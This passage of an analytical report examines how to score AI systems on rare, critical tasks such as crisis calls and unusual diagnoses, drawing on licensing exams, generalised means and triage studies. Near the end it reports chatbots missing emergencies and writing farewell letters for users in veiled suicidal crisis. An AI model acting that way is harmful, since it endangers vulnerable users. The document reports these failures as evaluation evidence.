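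The biggest problem for judging generality is that a narrow system can score very well. With the $1 million estimate, a program that handles every crisis call perfectly but fails at all the letters, complaints and diagnoses would score 79.9%, far ahead of the assistant. A designer could prevent this by capping the weight of any one task type, but the cap would then affect the result more than the estimated losses do.

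### Pass marks in licensing exams

Even a very large weight can't guarantee competence at a critical task, because a system can still offset some failures on that task with high scores on others. Suppose the clinic requires a total of 90% and gives crisis calls half the weight. An assistant that is perfect at everything else can pass while handling only 80% of crisis calls well. If the weight of crisis calls is w, the lowest crisis score that can pass is 1 − 0.1/w. This reaches 90% only when w is 1, which means the battery tests only crisis calls. A pass mark of 90% on crisis calls gives the same guarantee and lets the designer weight the other tasks in any way.

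Some licensing exams have such a rule. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) analysed a year of results from the practical part of a US dental exam, in which candidates do fillings, root canals and crowns on real or simulated patients. Candidates lose points for minor errors and can make several and still pass, but a single critical error means automatic failure. Drilling so deep that the tooth needs a crown is a critical error, whereas removing the decay but leaving the tooth not quite the right shape for a filling is minor, because the candidate can correct it in the next step.

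Three of the exam's four procedures distinguish between minor and critical errors. Candidates failed 31 of 711 attempts at those three. In 22 of the 31, they had enough points to pass but failed because of a critical error.

Examiners need a separate rule for critical errors only if ordinary performance doesn't predict them well. Minor errors predicted critical errors well for amalgam (silver) fillings, with a correlation of 0.55, but not for composite (tooth-coloured) fillings, where the correlation was only 0.06. All 11 failures on composite fillings came from critical errors alone. Critical errors were rare, so both correlations depend on a small number of cases. Still, they are a reason to test for dangerous mistakes directly instead of inferring their absence from a good total.

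Critical errors are difficult to judge, and a single judgement can decide a candidate's result. Normally three examiners score each piece of work independently, and an error counts only if at least two of them report it. Across all four procedures, examiners reported 280 critical errors, and colleagues confirmed only 111.

Suppose each of three examiners notices 70% of critical errors and wrongly reports one in 5% of good procedures, independently of the others. If one report is enough to fail a candidate, the exam misses about 3% of errors and fails 14% of good work. If two are required, the exam fails only 0.7% of good work but misses 22% of errors. Anyone using graders to decide whether an AI mishandled a crisis call would face the same trade-off.

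Deciding which errors are critical is harder still. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl warn that experts can overemphasize small parts of their field, and that regulators would rather fail some qualified candidates than license unqualified ones. The agency behind the dental exam decided that every error in a root canal was critical. Candidates failed 20% of their root canals, compared with 4% to 6% of the other procedures, though root canals may also be harder. An AI battery could also become too strict if each specialist who helped design it added another task that every system had to pass.

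Subtracting points for dangerous errors is a middle course between extra weight and automatic failure. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl describe simulated cases in the US Medical Licensing Examination that are scored this way. A candidate can still make up for such an error, but it counts against them more than doing nothing would have.

An exam also isn't usually the only check on a professional. Most professional credentials require education and experience too, although many certifications don't, according to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing. A dental exam can leave out a great deal because candidates have already been through dental school. If a test battery is the only evidence about an AI, it has to cover more of the critical tasks.

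### Averages that penalize low scores

With a pass mark of 90%, a system that scores 89% fails and one that scores 90% passes. Designers who find that too abrupt can use a generalised mean, the family of averages that Prunty and colleagues use to match AI systems to jobs. For n equally weighted scores, it is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of 1/s. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

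The first row of the table applies these averages to the medical assistant. The other two show what would happen if it were much worse at crisis calls:

| Crisis calls done well | Arithmetic (p = 1) | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 76.0% | 72.9% | 69.8% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 64.8% | 41.0% | 16.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

With the assistant's actual scores, the harmonic mean is only about 6 points lower than the arithmetic mean. An assistant that mishandles half of its crisis calls would still score nearly 70%. The harmonic mean lowers the result sharply only when one of the scores is close to zero.

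Lowering p doesn't remove the need to choose weights either. With frequency weights, the assistant scores 97.4% on the arithmetic mean, 97.3% on the geometric and 97.2% on the harmonic, because crisis calls are still only 0.1% of the total. Among these averages, only the minimum doesn't depend on the weights.

### When a score is zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied generalised means to Hendrycks and colleagues' ten ability scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati argues that the abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs lasting memory, so excellent mathematics shouldn't hide an inability to remember. To avoid having to pick one exponent, Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1:

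| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Fourati's measure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(The 58% is one point higher than the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.)

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, and a single zero should make the geometric mean zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with 0.000001, and the result depends heavily on that constant. Making it 100 times smaller would cut GPT-5's 16% to about 10%, because it multiplies a geometric mean of ten scores by the tenth root of 0.01, or about 0.63. Replacing the zero with 1% of human-level performance would raise the geometric mean to about 39%, and Fourati's overall measure from 24% to about 36%.

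The paper also applies the constant inconsistently, to scores from 0 to 100 in the main formula but from 0 to 1 in the appendix, where it is effectively 100 times larger. The published 16% matches the appendix's version.

Fourati suggests treating the constant as the smallest competence a test could detect. That is sensible, but it implies a much larger constant, because a test with a hundred questions can't distinguish a system that succeeds one time in a million from one that never succeeds.

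Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. The ordinary average rises by 3 points and the geometric mean by nearly 40. More than half of the geometric mean's gain comes from raising memory storage from 0% to 1%, which would make little difference to users.

Results also depend on the level at which the designer stops letting high scores offset low ones. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is itself an average of five components, including a zero for adapting to new rules. Fourati finds that a weighted geometric mean of those components would be 19%. The component that scored zero causes this drop, though it is worth only 1% of the whole battery.

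Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to its 24% on the measure than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't have a common unit and two matches could easily be coincidence.

The same sensitivity affects a public leaderboard. SWE-fficiency is a benchmark of 498 tasks in which AI agents try to make real software run faster. The score on each task is the agent's speed-up divided by an expert's, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the task scores, with any below 0.001 counted as 0.001. The harmonic mean is 498 divided by the sum of 1/score across all tasks. Matching the expert adds 1 to that sum, doing twice as well adds 0.5, and a score at the 0.001 minimum adds 1,000. An agent that breaks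 the software is scored as if it had changed nothing, so a failure lowers the overall score most on tasks where the expert's speed-up was largest.

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited eight agents' results. Each agent's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of its sum. The agent running Claude Opus 4.5 got 98.6% of the expert's speed-up on its median task, but its total was only 0.225, and one task out of 498 made up a third of its sum.

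Raising the minimum score from 0.001 to 0.5 changed the ranks of six of the eight agents. Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and GPT-5 from second to fifth. Chen and colleagues accept that some users want heavy penalties for terrible results, but they object that readers can't tell whether a rank reflects an agent's overall performance or a few such results. For critical tasks, a separate pass mark is easier to interpret because it shows which task the system failed.

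### AGI as a floor

Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate how well a system performs separately from how broad its abilities are. This doesn't settle whether a system must always pass certain tasks, because it could be excellent at nearly everything and still be useless in a crisis.

Morris and colleagues, who build on that framework, take a stricter view. They hold that a system's floor, the lowest score across its general capabilities, determines its level of AGI, and that its strengths are spikes above that floor. If the medical assistant's four task types were the whole profile, its 50% on crisis calls would determine its level. But their profile consists of fairly broad skills, so crisis calls would affect the floor only if the designer listed crisis handling separately or if failures on those calls lowered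 the assistant's score on a broader skill.

A floor is a poor measure of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so their floors were identical, although GPT-5's total was more than twice as high. Morris and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the whole profile as well as the floor. They think a system that is very strong in some areas could transform parts of society long before its floor reaches the level of AGI, as long as it has a minimum level of abilities such as memory and planning.

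### Tasks that can't be skipped

One economic argument for paying so much attention to the weakest ability is that, in many kinds of work, one bad step ruins the result. The economist Michael Kremer described this in 1993 as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the theory's simplest form, a product works only if every step succeeds. Ten independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time give a good product 90% of the time. If one step drops to 50%, the result falls to 46%, and perfecting the other nine raises it only to 50%.

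Economists often describe less extreme cases with a CES production function, a generalised mean of the inputs. Its exponent is p = 1 − 1/σ, where σ measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a job has two equally important tasks and σ is 0.5, so p is −1. If AI makes the first task free and unlimited while the second stays the same, output only doubles. If the tasks could fully replace each other (p = 1), output would grow without limit.

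This supports a low exponent for tasks that are steps in the same piece of work. To diagnose an unfamiliar disease, a doctor has to take a history, notice the detail that doesn't fit, think of the right disease and order a test that can confirm it. Being brilliant at the other three steps helps little if the doctor always misses that detail.

The argument doesn't apply to unrelated tasks. A letter to an insurer is just as useful if the assistant that wrote it can't translate Faroese. The argument can apply to crisis handling, even if a table lists it as a separate task, because a patient who starts by asking about a letter may go on to mention suicide. Unless the assistant can pass the conversation to somebody else in time, it can't be limited to letters.

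People can often do the steps a system can't. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems are more likely to complement human workers than to replace them, and may need people to bridge the gaps between tasks. A weakness at one task therefore limits what a system can do alone more than it limits its usefulness. It matters more for definitions of AGI that require independence, such as OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems", than for those that allow human help.

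### Whether anyone would pass

A rule that disqualifies a system for a single failure could also disqualify almost every human. Suppose the pass mark is the human median on each of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. If those faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be higher, but it couldn't be more than half.

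Even when each pass mark is low, most people can fail at least one if there are many. If 90% of people reach each mark and the abilities are unrelated, 35% pass all the marks when there are ten, and fewer than 1% do when there are 47, the number of components Hendrycks and colleagues use.

Morris and colleagues reply that no single person is equally good at everything, so systems should be compared with an aggregate of people. This avoids penalizing a system because one unusually gifted person beats it. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, since a system would still have to match the aggregate at everything, which hardly any individual can do.

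Licensing suggests that it is better to have few pass marks and set them at a safe minimum. In the dental exam, candidates passed about 96% of their attempts at the three procedures that have separate critical errors. Similarly, if a battery has two critical task types and 98% of suitable people reach the mark on each, at least 96% of them pass both.

The pass mark can also allow for asking for help. A dentist who finds a suspicious lump doesn't have to treat it, but does have to notice it and refer the patient. For crisis calls, the mark could require a system to recognize the danger and transfer the caller to a trained person, which many ordinary adults could do. For unfamiliar diseases, recognizing that a case is unusual and sending it to a specialist would be a fairer requirement than making the right diagnosis, which nearly all ordinary adults and plenty of doctors would fail to do.

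Pass marks set this way are easiest to defend as rules about what a system should be allowed to do. Examiners who fail a dental candidate judge that the person could not safely treat patients, not that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, a clinic could refuse to let an assistant answer crisis calls because it handles only half of them well, without deciding whether the assistant is general. To count the same failure against the assistant's generality, the clinic would also have to argue that the failure reveals a gap in its abilities, because high stakes show only that such a gap would be harmful.

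## Whether failing rare tasks shows a lack of generality

One argument for treating failures on rare tasks as gaps in ability is about preparation:

1. A general system copes with tasks that nothing prepared it for.
2. Rare tasks are the ones a system is least prepared for.
3. So rare tasks are the best test of whether a system is general.

If this is right, unfamiliar diagnoses deserve a large evidence weight even when nobody pays for them and a mistake does little harm.

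### Rare tasks and new tasks

The first premise is close to what AGI originally meant. Burnell and colleagues quote the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which described systems that could learn to handle kinds of problems unknown to them when they were built. Even a system trained on every task people now bring to it would need this ability to stay as useful, because new drugs, laws and software keep appearing. But coping with novelty is only part of generality, since a system that mastered any new board game in minutes but couldn't follow a conversation would still be narrow.

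The second premise is weaker. How prepared a system is depends on its training, while how rare a task is depends on what people ask for:

| | Well covered in training | New to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Common request | A standard letter to an insurer | The same letter, the day after the insurer changes its rules |
| Rare request | A disease that few doctors see but most textbooks describe | A disease that doctors first described last month |

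Suicidal crises are rare, but OpenAI works specifically on how its models respond to them, so a model that handles one badly has failed despite preparation. That may worry users more than a failure on an unfamiliar task, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles tasks it wasn't prepared for.

Suppose a general system would diagnose 80% of new diseases and 90% of rare textbook diseases, while a narrow system would diagnose 20% and 85%. The narrow system is then four times as likely as the general one to fail on a new disease (80% against 20%), but only 1.5 times as likely to fail on a rare textbook one (15% against 10%). This supports giving new tasks extra evidence weight, whether they are rare or common. New versions of common tasks are also more practical for testing, because testers can write thousands of them.

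Testers often can't find out what a system was trained on. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Testers can also write tasks about events that happened after the training ended.

ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty directly by putting models in unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). But *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that Astra invented its own notation for unfamiliar environments and couldn't carry it over from one task to the next, whereas a person would reuse a shorthand that had proved useful. These results make it harder to assume that a leading model fails rare tasks because it can't handle anything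 new, although a new puzzle with fixed rules is a much more orderly problem than a patient with a new disease.

### Failing sometimes and failing always

A system can also fail a task that it is able to do, because it does the task unreliably. Researchers who run each task several times often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a system has an independent 90% chance of success on each run of every task, its pass^8 is only 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), though its pass@8 is nearly 100%. A system that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8, averaged over the tasks, is 90%.

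Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, five times each. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, a system with a 60% chance of success at every task would score 0.04, while one that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest would score 1.

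Consistency was low for all 15 models, even those that did the tasks well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across about two years of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. The overall reliability score combines consistency, whether the system copes with rewording and technical faults, and how well its stated confidence predicts success.

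Neither set of tasks was chosen for rarity, so the results don't show how many failures on rare tasks come from inconsistency. The proportion probably varies a lot. In the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, most sets of repeated attempts had the same outcome every time, so inconsistency could explain fewer of the failures there.

Some apparent unreliability is a real gap in ability. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Suppose an assistant recognizes a crisis when a caller mentions suicide, but misses it when a caller says that everyone would be better off without them. The assistant has a consistent gap that a general system shouldn't have, even though its record over many calls might look random. The case that the ability exists is stronger if the result changes between identical runs.

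How often someone must succeed at a task to count as able to do it depends partly on how often competent people succeed. People would say that a basketball player who makes half of their free throws can shoot free throws, but not that a pilot who lands safely half the time can land a plane.

### How people do on rare tasks

People also fail at rare tasks, including tasks they are trained to do. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search for target objects in displays somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that searchers often saw the target just after pressing the key for "no". They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit, and let half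 of them correct their previous answer:

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Most of the extra misses were therefore slips that people could correct. Later research suggests the problem isn't always so easy to fix. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn" and lists studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but are more likely to miss the same hard-to-see targets every time.

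For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months, so that about 1% of all the scans showed cancer. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during routine screening, and at least one of the six found each of the other eight. The higher frequency of cancer may not fully explain the improvement, because the radiologists also knew the second session was an experiment. But the results show that specialists can miss a rare case they are able to recognize.

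Missing a rare case can result from good judgement. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 10,000 and always causes a certain symptom, which 1% of other patients also have. Among 10,000 patients, about 101 will have the symptom, and one of those will have the disease. A doctor who always attributes the symptom to a more common cause will be right about 99% of the time but miss every case of the disease. A better doctor may also think the common cause is more likely, but will order a test if missing the disease would be dangerous.

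Testers could apply the hospital study's design to an AI by giving it the same cases twice, once scattered among thousands of ordinary ones and once in a set where half the cases are unusual and the AI has been told so. If it finds the disease only in the second set, it is making the same kind of mistake as the radiologists. If it misses the disease both times, it more likely lacks the ability to find it.

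People also do badly on rare tasks because they lack practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong and a human operator has to take over. Operators' manual skills fade without use, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Automation therefore leaves them with the hardest cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends training operators in general problem-solving strategies. This is a human version of the preparedness argument, but it also implies that people need practice before they can cope with the unexpected.

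The same process could lower the human standard for AI. If clinics give routine complaints to an AI, doctors may get worse at noticing the unusual ones. An AI could then reach human level on unfamiliar diagnoses without improving, unless the test's designer had measured the doctors' skill beforehand.

### One adult, a specialist or a profession

An AI's result on rare diseases can look excellent or poor depending on which people it is compared with. Suppose an ordinary adult can diagnose almost none of them, and each of 50 specialists can recognize 10%, independently of the others. Together, the 50 specialists would recognize about 99.5% of the diseases (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The medical assistant's 60% on unfamiliar diagnoses would be far better than any one of these people but much worse than the whole group. A real profession would diagnose fewer than 99.5%, because patients have to reach the right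 specialist.

DeepMind's framework compares AI systems with individual adults. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and text, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. They expect a system that beats the median adult on all ten to do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. They add that even a representative sample probably won't include the full range of human ability, so such a result would need further scrutiny.

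This baseline works well for abilities that most adults have but badly for rare ones. Nearly everyone in the sample would fail to diagnose a rare disease, so an AI could reach the 99th percentile on that task while missing most cases. The framework partly avoids this problem by testing broad faculties instead of professional knowledge. These tests might detect weak learning or reasoning that makes an unfamiliar disease hard for an AI to diagnose, but they might not reveal that the AI doesn't know about the disease.

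The right standard depends on the claim. If the claim is that an AI has the general abilities of a person, it makes sense to compare it with ordinary adults, who can usually tell that a caller is in danger but can't diagnose a rare disease. If the claim is that it can replace a doctor, the comparison should be with doctors, including their ability to consult one another. The whole profession is the right standard only if the claim is that AI could replace medicine as a whole. A system could fall well short of that standard and still be more general than any person.

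### Whether stakes reveal anything about ability

Scaling up a cake recipe and working out a child's dose of medicine can take the same arithmetic. A system that gets the arithmetic wrong has the same gap in ability in both cases, though only the dosing mistake could hurt someone. That is a good reason to consider stakes when deciding where to use a system, but not when judging how general it is.

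Several frameworks make a similar separation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity as four separate properties of an AI agent, and argues that each raises its own governance questions. Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, so that a good average can't hide rare catastrophic mistakes. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of cognitive faculties can't replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

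Recognizing that the stakes are high is itself an ability. A sensible adult might scale a cake recipe once but check a drug dose twice, or ask a pharmacist. If an AI takes no more care with the dose than with the recipe, it lacks an ability that most people have. Testers can give it pairs of tasks that differ only in how serious a mistake would be, and see whether it checks its work, asks a question or hands over to a person more often when a mistake would be more serious. This lets them include stakes in a test of ability without weighting each task by the losses that failure would cause.

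### Two views that give rare failures less weight

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that generality is the wrong aim. They say evolution made people good at a small set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is much worse at chess than a computer program that isn't especially hard to write.

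Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but most definitions of AGI concern the range of things people do, and Carlsen's chess doesn't show that people lack that range.

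As an alternative, Goldfeder and colleagues propose AI that can learn to surpass humans at anything humans do, and at useful tasks humans can't do, measured by how quickly it learns. Failing to diagnose a new disease at first would then matter less than how many cases the system needed to see before it succeeded. This fits the first premise of the preparedness argument well, but rare tasks offer few cases to learn from, and a caller in crisis can't wait for the system to improve. The weighting problem also remains, because someone has to decide how to combine the learning speeds and which tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of usefulness open.

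One recommendation for high-stakes work such as medicine is to build the strongest possible specialist systems and combine them where necessary. Something would still have to recognize, for example, that a conversation about an insurance letter had become a crisis, and send it to the right specialist. Doing that takes a fairly general ability.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, take almost the opposite view. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. They treat humans as the model of general intelligence and judge AI by accumulating evidence, as people judge one another, instead of setting a single decisive test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their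 three levels of evidence:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues conclude that leading language models have reached the first two. They don't require the third, since hardly any humans reach it.

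A strong point in favour of their approach to rare tasks is that we don't deny that people are intelligent when they miss a tumour or freeze in an emergency. But the choice of evidence gives some tasks more weight than others. Olympiad problems are among the things AI does best, and defining the expert level by months of learning on the job could give a different result. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the commentary, also objects that it shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because someone can be generally intelligent and still be unable to do most of the jobs that some definitions of AGI require.

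### Separate milestones

In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test. 虎嗅网 reports that when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that AGI no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. A fixed term had replaced the part of the contract that depended on reaching AGI.

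People who need a more definite standard can name the abilities they care about and set a separate milestone for each, so that they don't have to weigh success at one against failure at another. A milestone for automating AI research might be that a laboratory's research would continue at the same pace if its human researchers stopped work. One for crisis calls might be that a system recognizes danger and transfers the caller at least as reliably as a trained volunteer.

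A single total score can understate the importance of an ability such as automating AI research. An AI that could do this might speed up progress in every other ability, even if it were still bad at crisis calls. But in a battery such as GDPval, going from complete failure to complete success in one occupation would add only 2.3 points to the total, whereas a separate milestone would make the change obvious.

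The designer still has to weight the tasks within a milestone, and if every task is necessary, the one that AI does worst matters most. AI research includes choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and deciding whether to believe the results. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, which could mean that the models are far from the milestone or that they lack only one step.

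Passing many milestones also wouldn't show that a system was general. Ten specialized systems could pass ten milestones between them, and one system could pass all ten because its developers had prepared it for each. So one of the milestones would have to use tasks that nobody had named in advance. Independent testers could write these after the system's training ended, mix rare requests with new versions of common ones, and give the same tasks to people.

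## How AI systems handle crises, unusual diagnoses and other rare cases

A good average score could predict which of two AI systems handles rare, critical cases better, or how often one system handles them well. The ranking can be enough for a clinic choosing between two assistants, but the clinic needs the success rate to decide whether to use either of them in an emergency.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives both for triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers collected 150 answers about breathing problems from each of three chatbots, 50 of them on high-risk cases. The table shows how often the advice matched the researchers' answer or one they considered acceptable:

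| Chatbot | All answers | High-risk cases | Other cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 84% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 72% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 62% | 82% |

ChatGPT came first and Grok last in every column, so the average score predicted the ranking, but it was a worse guide to the success rate on high-risk cases. All three chatbots did worse on these than on other cases, by margins ranging from 7 points for ChatGPT to 20 for Grok. Grok mishandled one in four cases overall, but nearly two in five high-risk cases. All three companies have since released newer models.

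### Medical emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the most detailed test of it the next month, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 answers in all.

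Three doctors decided how urgent each case was. For half of the cases they considered only one answer correct:

| Correct advice | Answers | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% |

Overall, 66% of these answers were correct. The errors were concentrated in the least and most urgent cases. ChatGPT Health told many people with minor problems to see a doctor and told half of the emergency patients that they could wait a day or two.

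The 52% miss rate is less reliable than it seems because the 64 emergency answers behind it came from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack that an inhaler hadn't relieved, and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those answers. Pooling the six scenarios lowers the miss rate to 17%, but a test with more asthma attacks would raise it again.

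ChatGPT Health could recognize textbook emergencies but did badly when the danger was that the patient would get worse. In one answer about asthma, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but then gave reasons not to worry, such as that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few cases from the two extremes, and a reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* offers a similar explanation. The perfect record on strokes counts against the simplest version of this idea, since a stroke is as extreme as an asthma attack. But strokes are very well described, so the problem may be that the data contain too few cases of particular emergencies.

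Adding the blood tests and other findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly because it sent far fewer people with minor problems to a doctor. Its accuracy on those cases rose from 5% to 66%. There was no sign of improvement in emergencies, where a mistake could kill someone. The share of emergency answers that understated the urgency went from 47% to 56%, a change small enough to be chance.

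A stricter way to score the test is to fail a case if any of its 16 variants gets a dangerous answer. ChatGPT Health would then fail three of the four emergency cases (two scenarios in two versions each), passing only ketoacidosis without blood tests. Its advice on borderline cases also changed 13% of the time when a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. Nearly all the changed answers were still ones the doctors accepted.

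The doctors who set the correct answers didn't take the test, so the results can't show whether a nurse on a telephone helpline would have done better. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

Errors aren't concentrated in the most urgent cases in every triage test. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models rated urgency correctly 89% of the time. They generally recognized emergencies and were more likely to confuse cases that needed a routine appointment with those that could wait at home. But half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%, and any tendency towards caution would have raised the models' scores.

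*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of tools that patients or clinics had used, found that the tools understated the urgency of 2% to 17% of cases. None of the studies it covered attributed a serious injury to the AI. In one study, 14 of 126 assessments understated the urgency, but none of those 14 involved life-threatening symptoms. These results are reassuring about the average patient, but the samples included too few emergencies to show much about how the tools would handle one.

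### Suicidal users

The best recent chatbots seem to be good at noticing that a user is suicidal. They are less dependable in what they do next.

The most favourable evidence comes from *K-Bench* (September 2026), which tested 33 models from 14 companies on 200 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse, with some harmless conversations mixed in. The leading models scored above 95 on its combined measure of handling risk. Weaker models differed widely in how well they explored the danger, and extra reasoning time did not improve results on average. GPT-4o, an older model, did the marking and agreed with clinicians on 94% of the items they both marked. That agreement is good, but probably not good enough to separate a model that scores 96 from one that scores 98.

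A larger test found a weakness that such scores could hide. InternetUA's *Провал захисту ШІ* (2026) reports that the research group Transluce tested dozens of chatbots in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real requests to make the simulations realistic. The chatbots had become better at responding to open danger and hardly ever encouraged self-harm. But most would still carry out indirect requests, such as writing a farewell letter, and some gave a helpline number in the same reply. Transluce's chief scientist said the models struggle to recognize veiled signs of distress in long conversations.

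In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported in October on research that found a similar split, with chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Crises have common and rare forms too, and a test can produce a high average if most of its cases involve people who say fairly plainly that they are in danger. The medical assistant in this report's running example has a single score for crisis calls. If nine in ten callers are explicit about the danger, it could help all of them, miss every veiled request and still score 90%.

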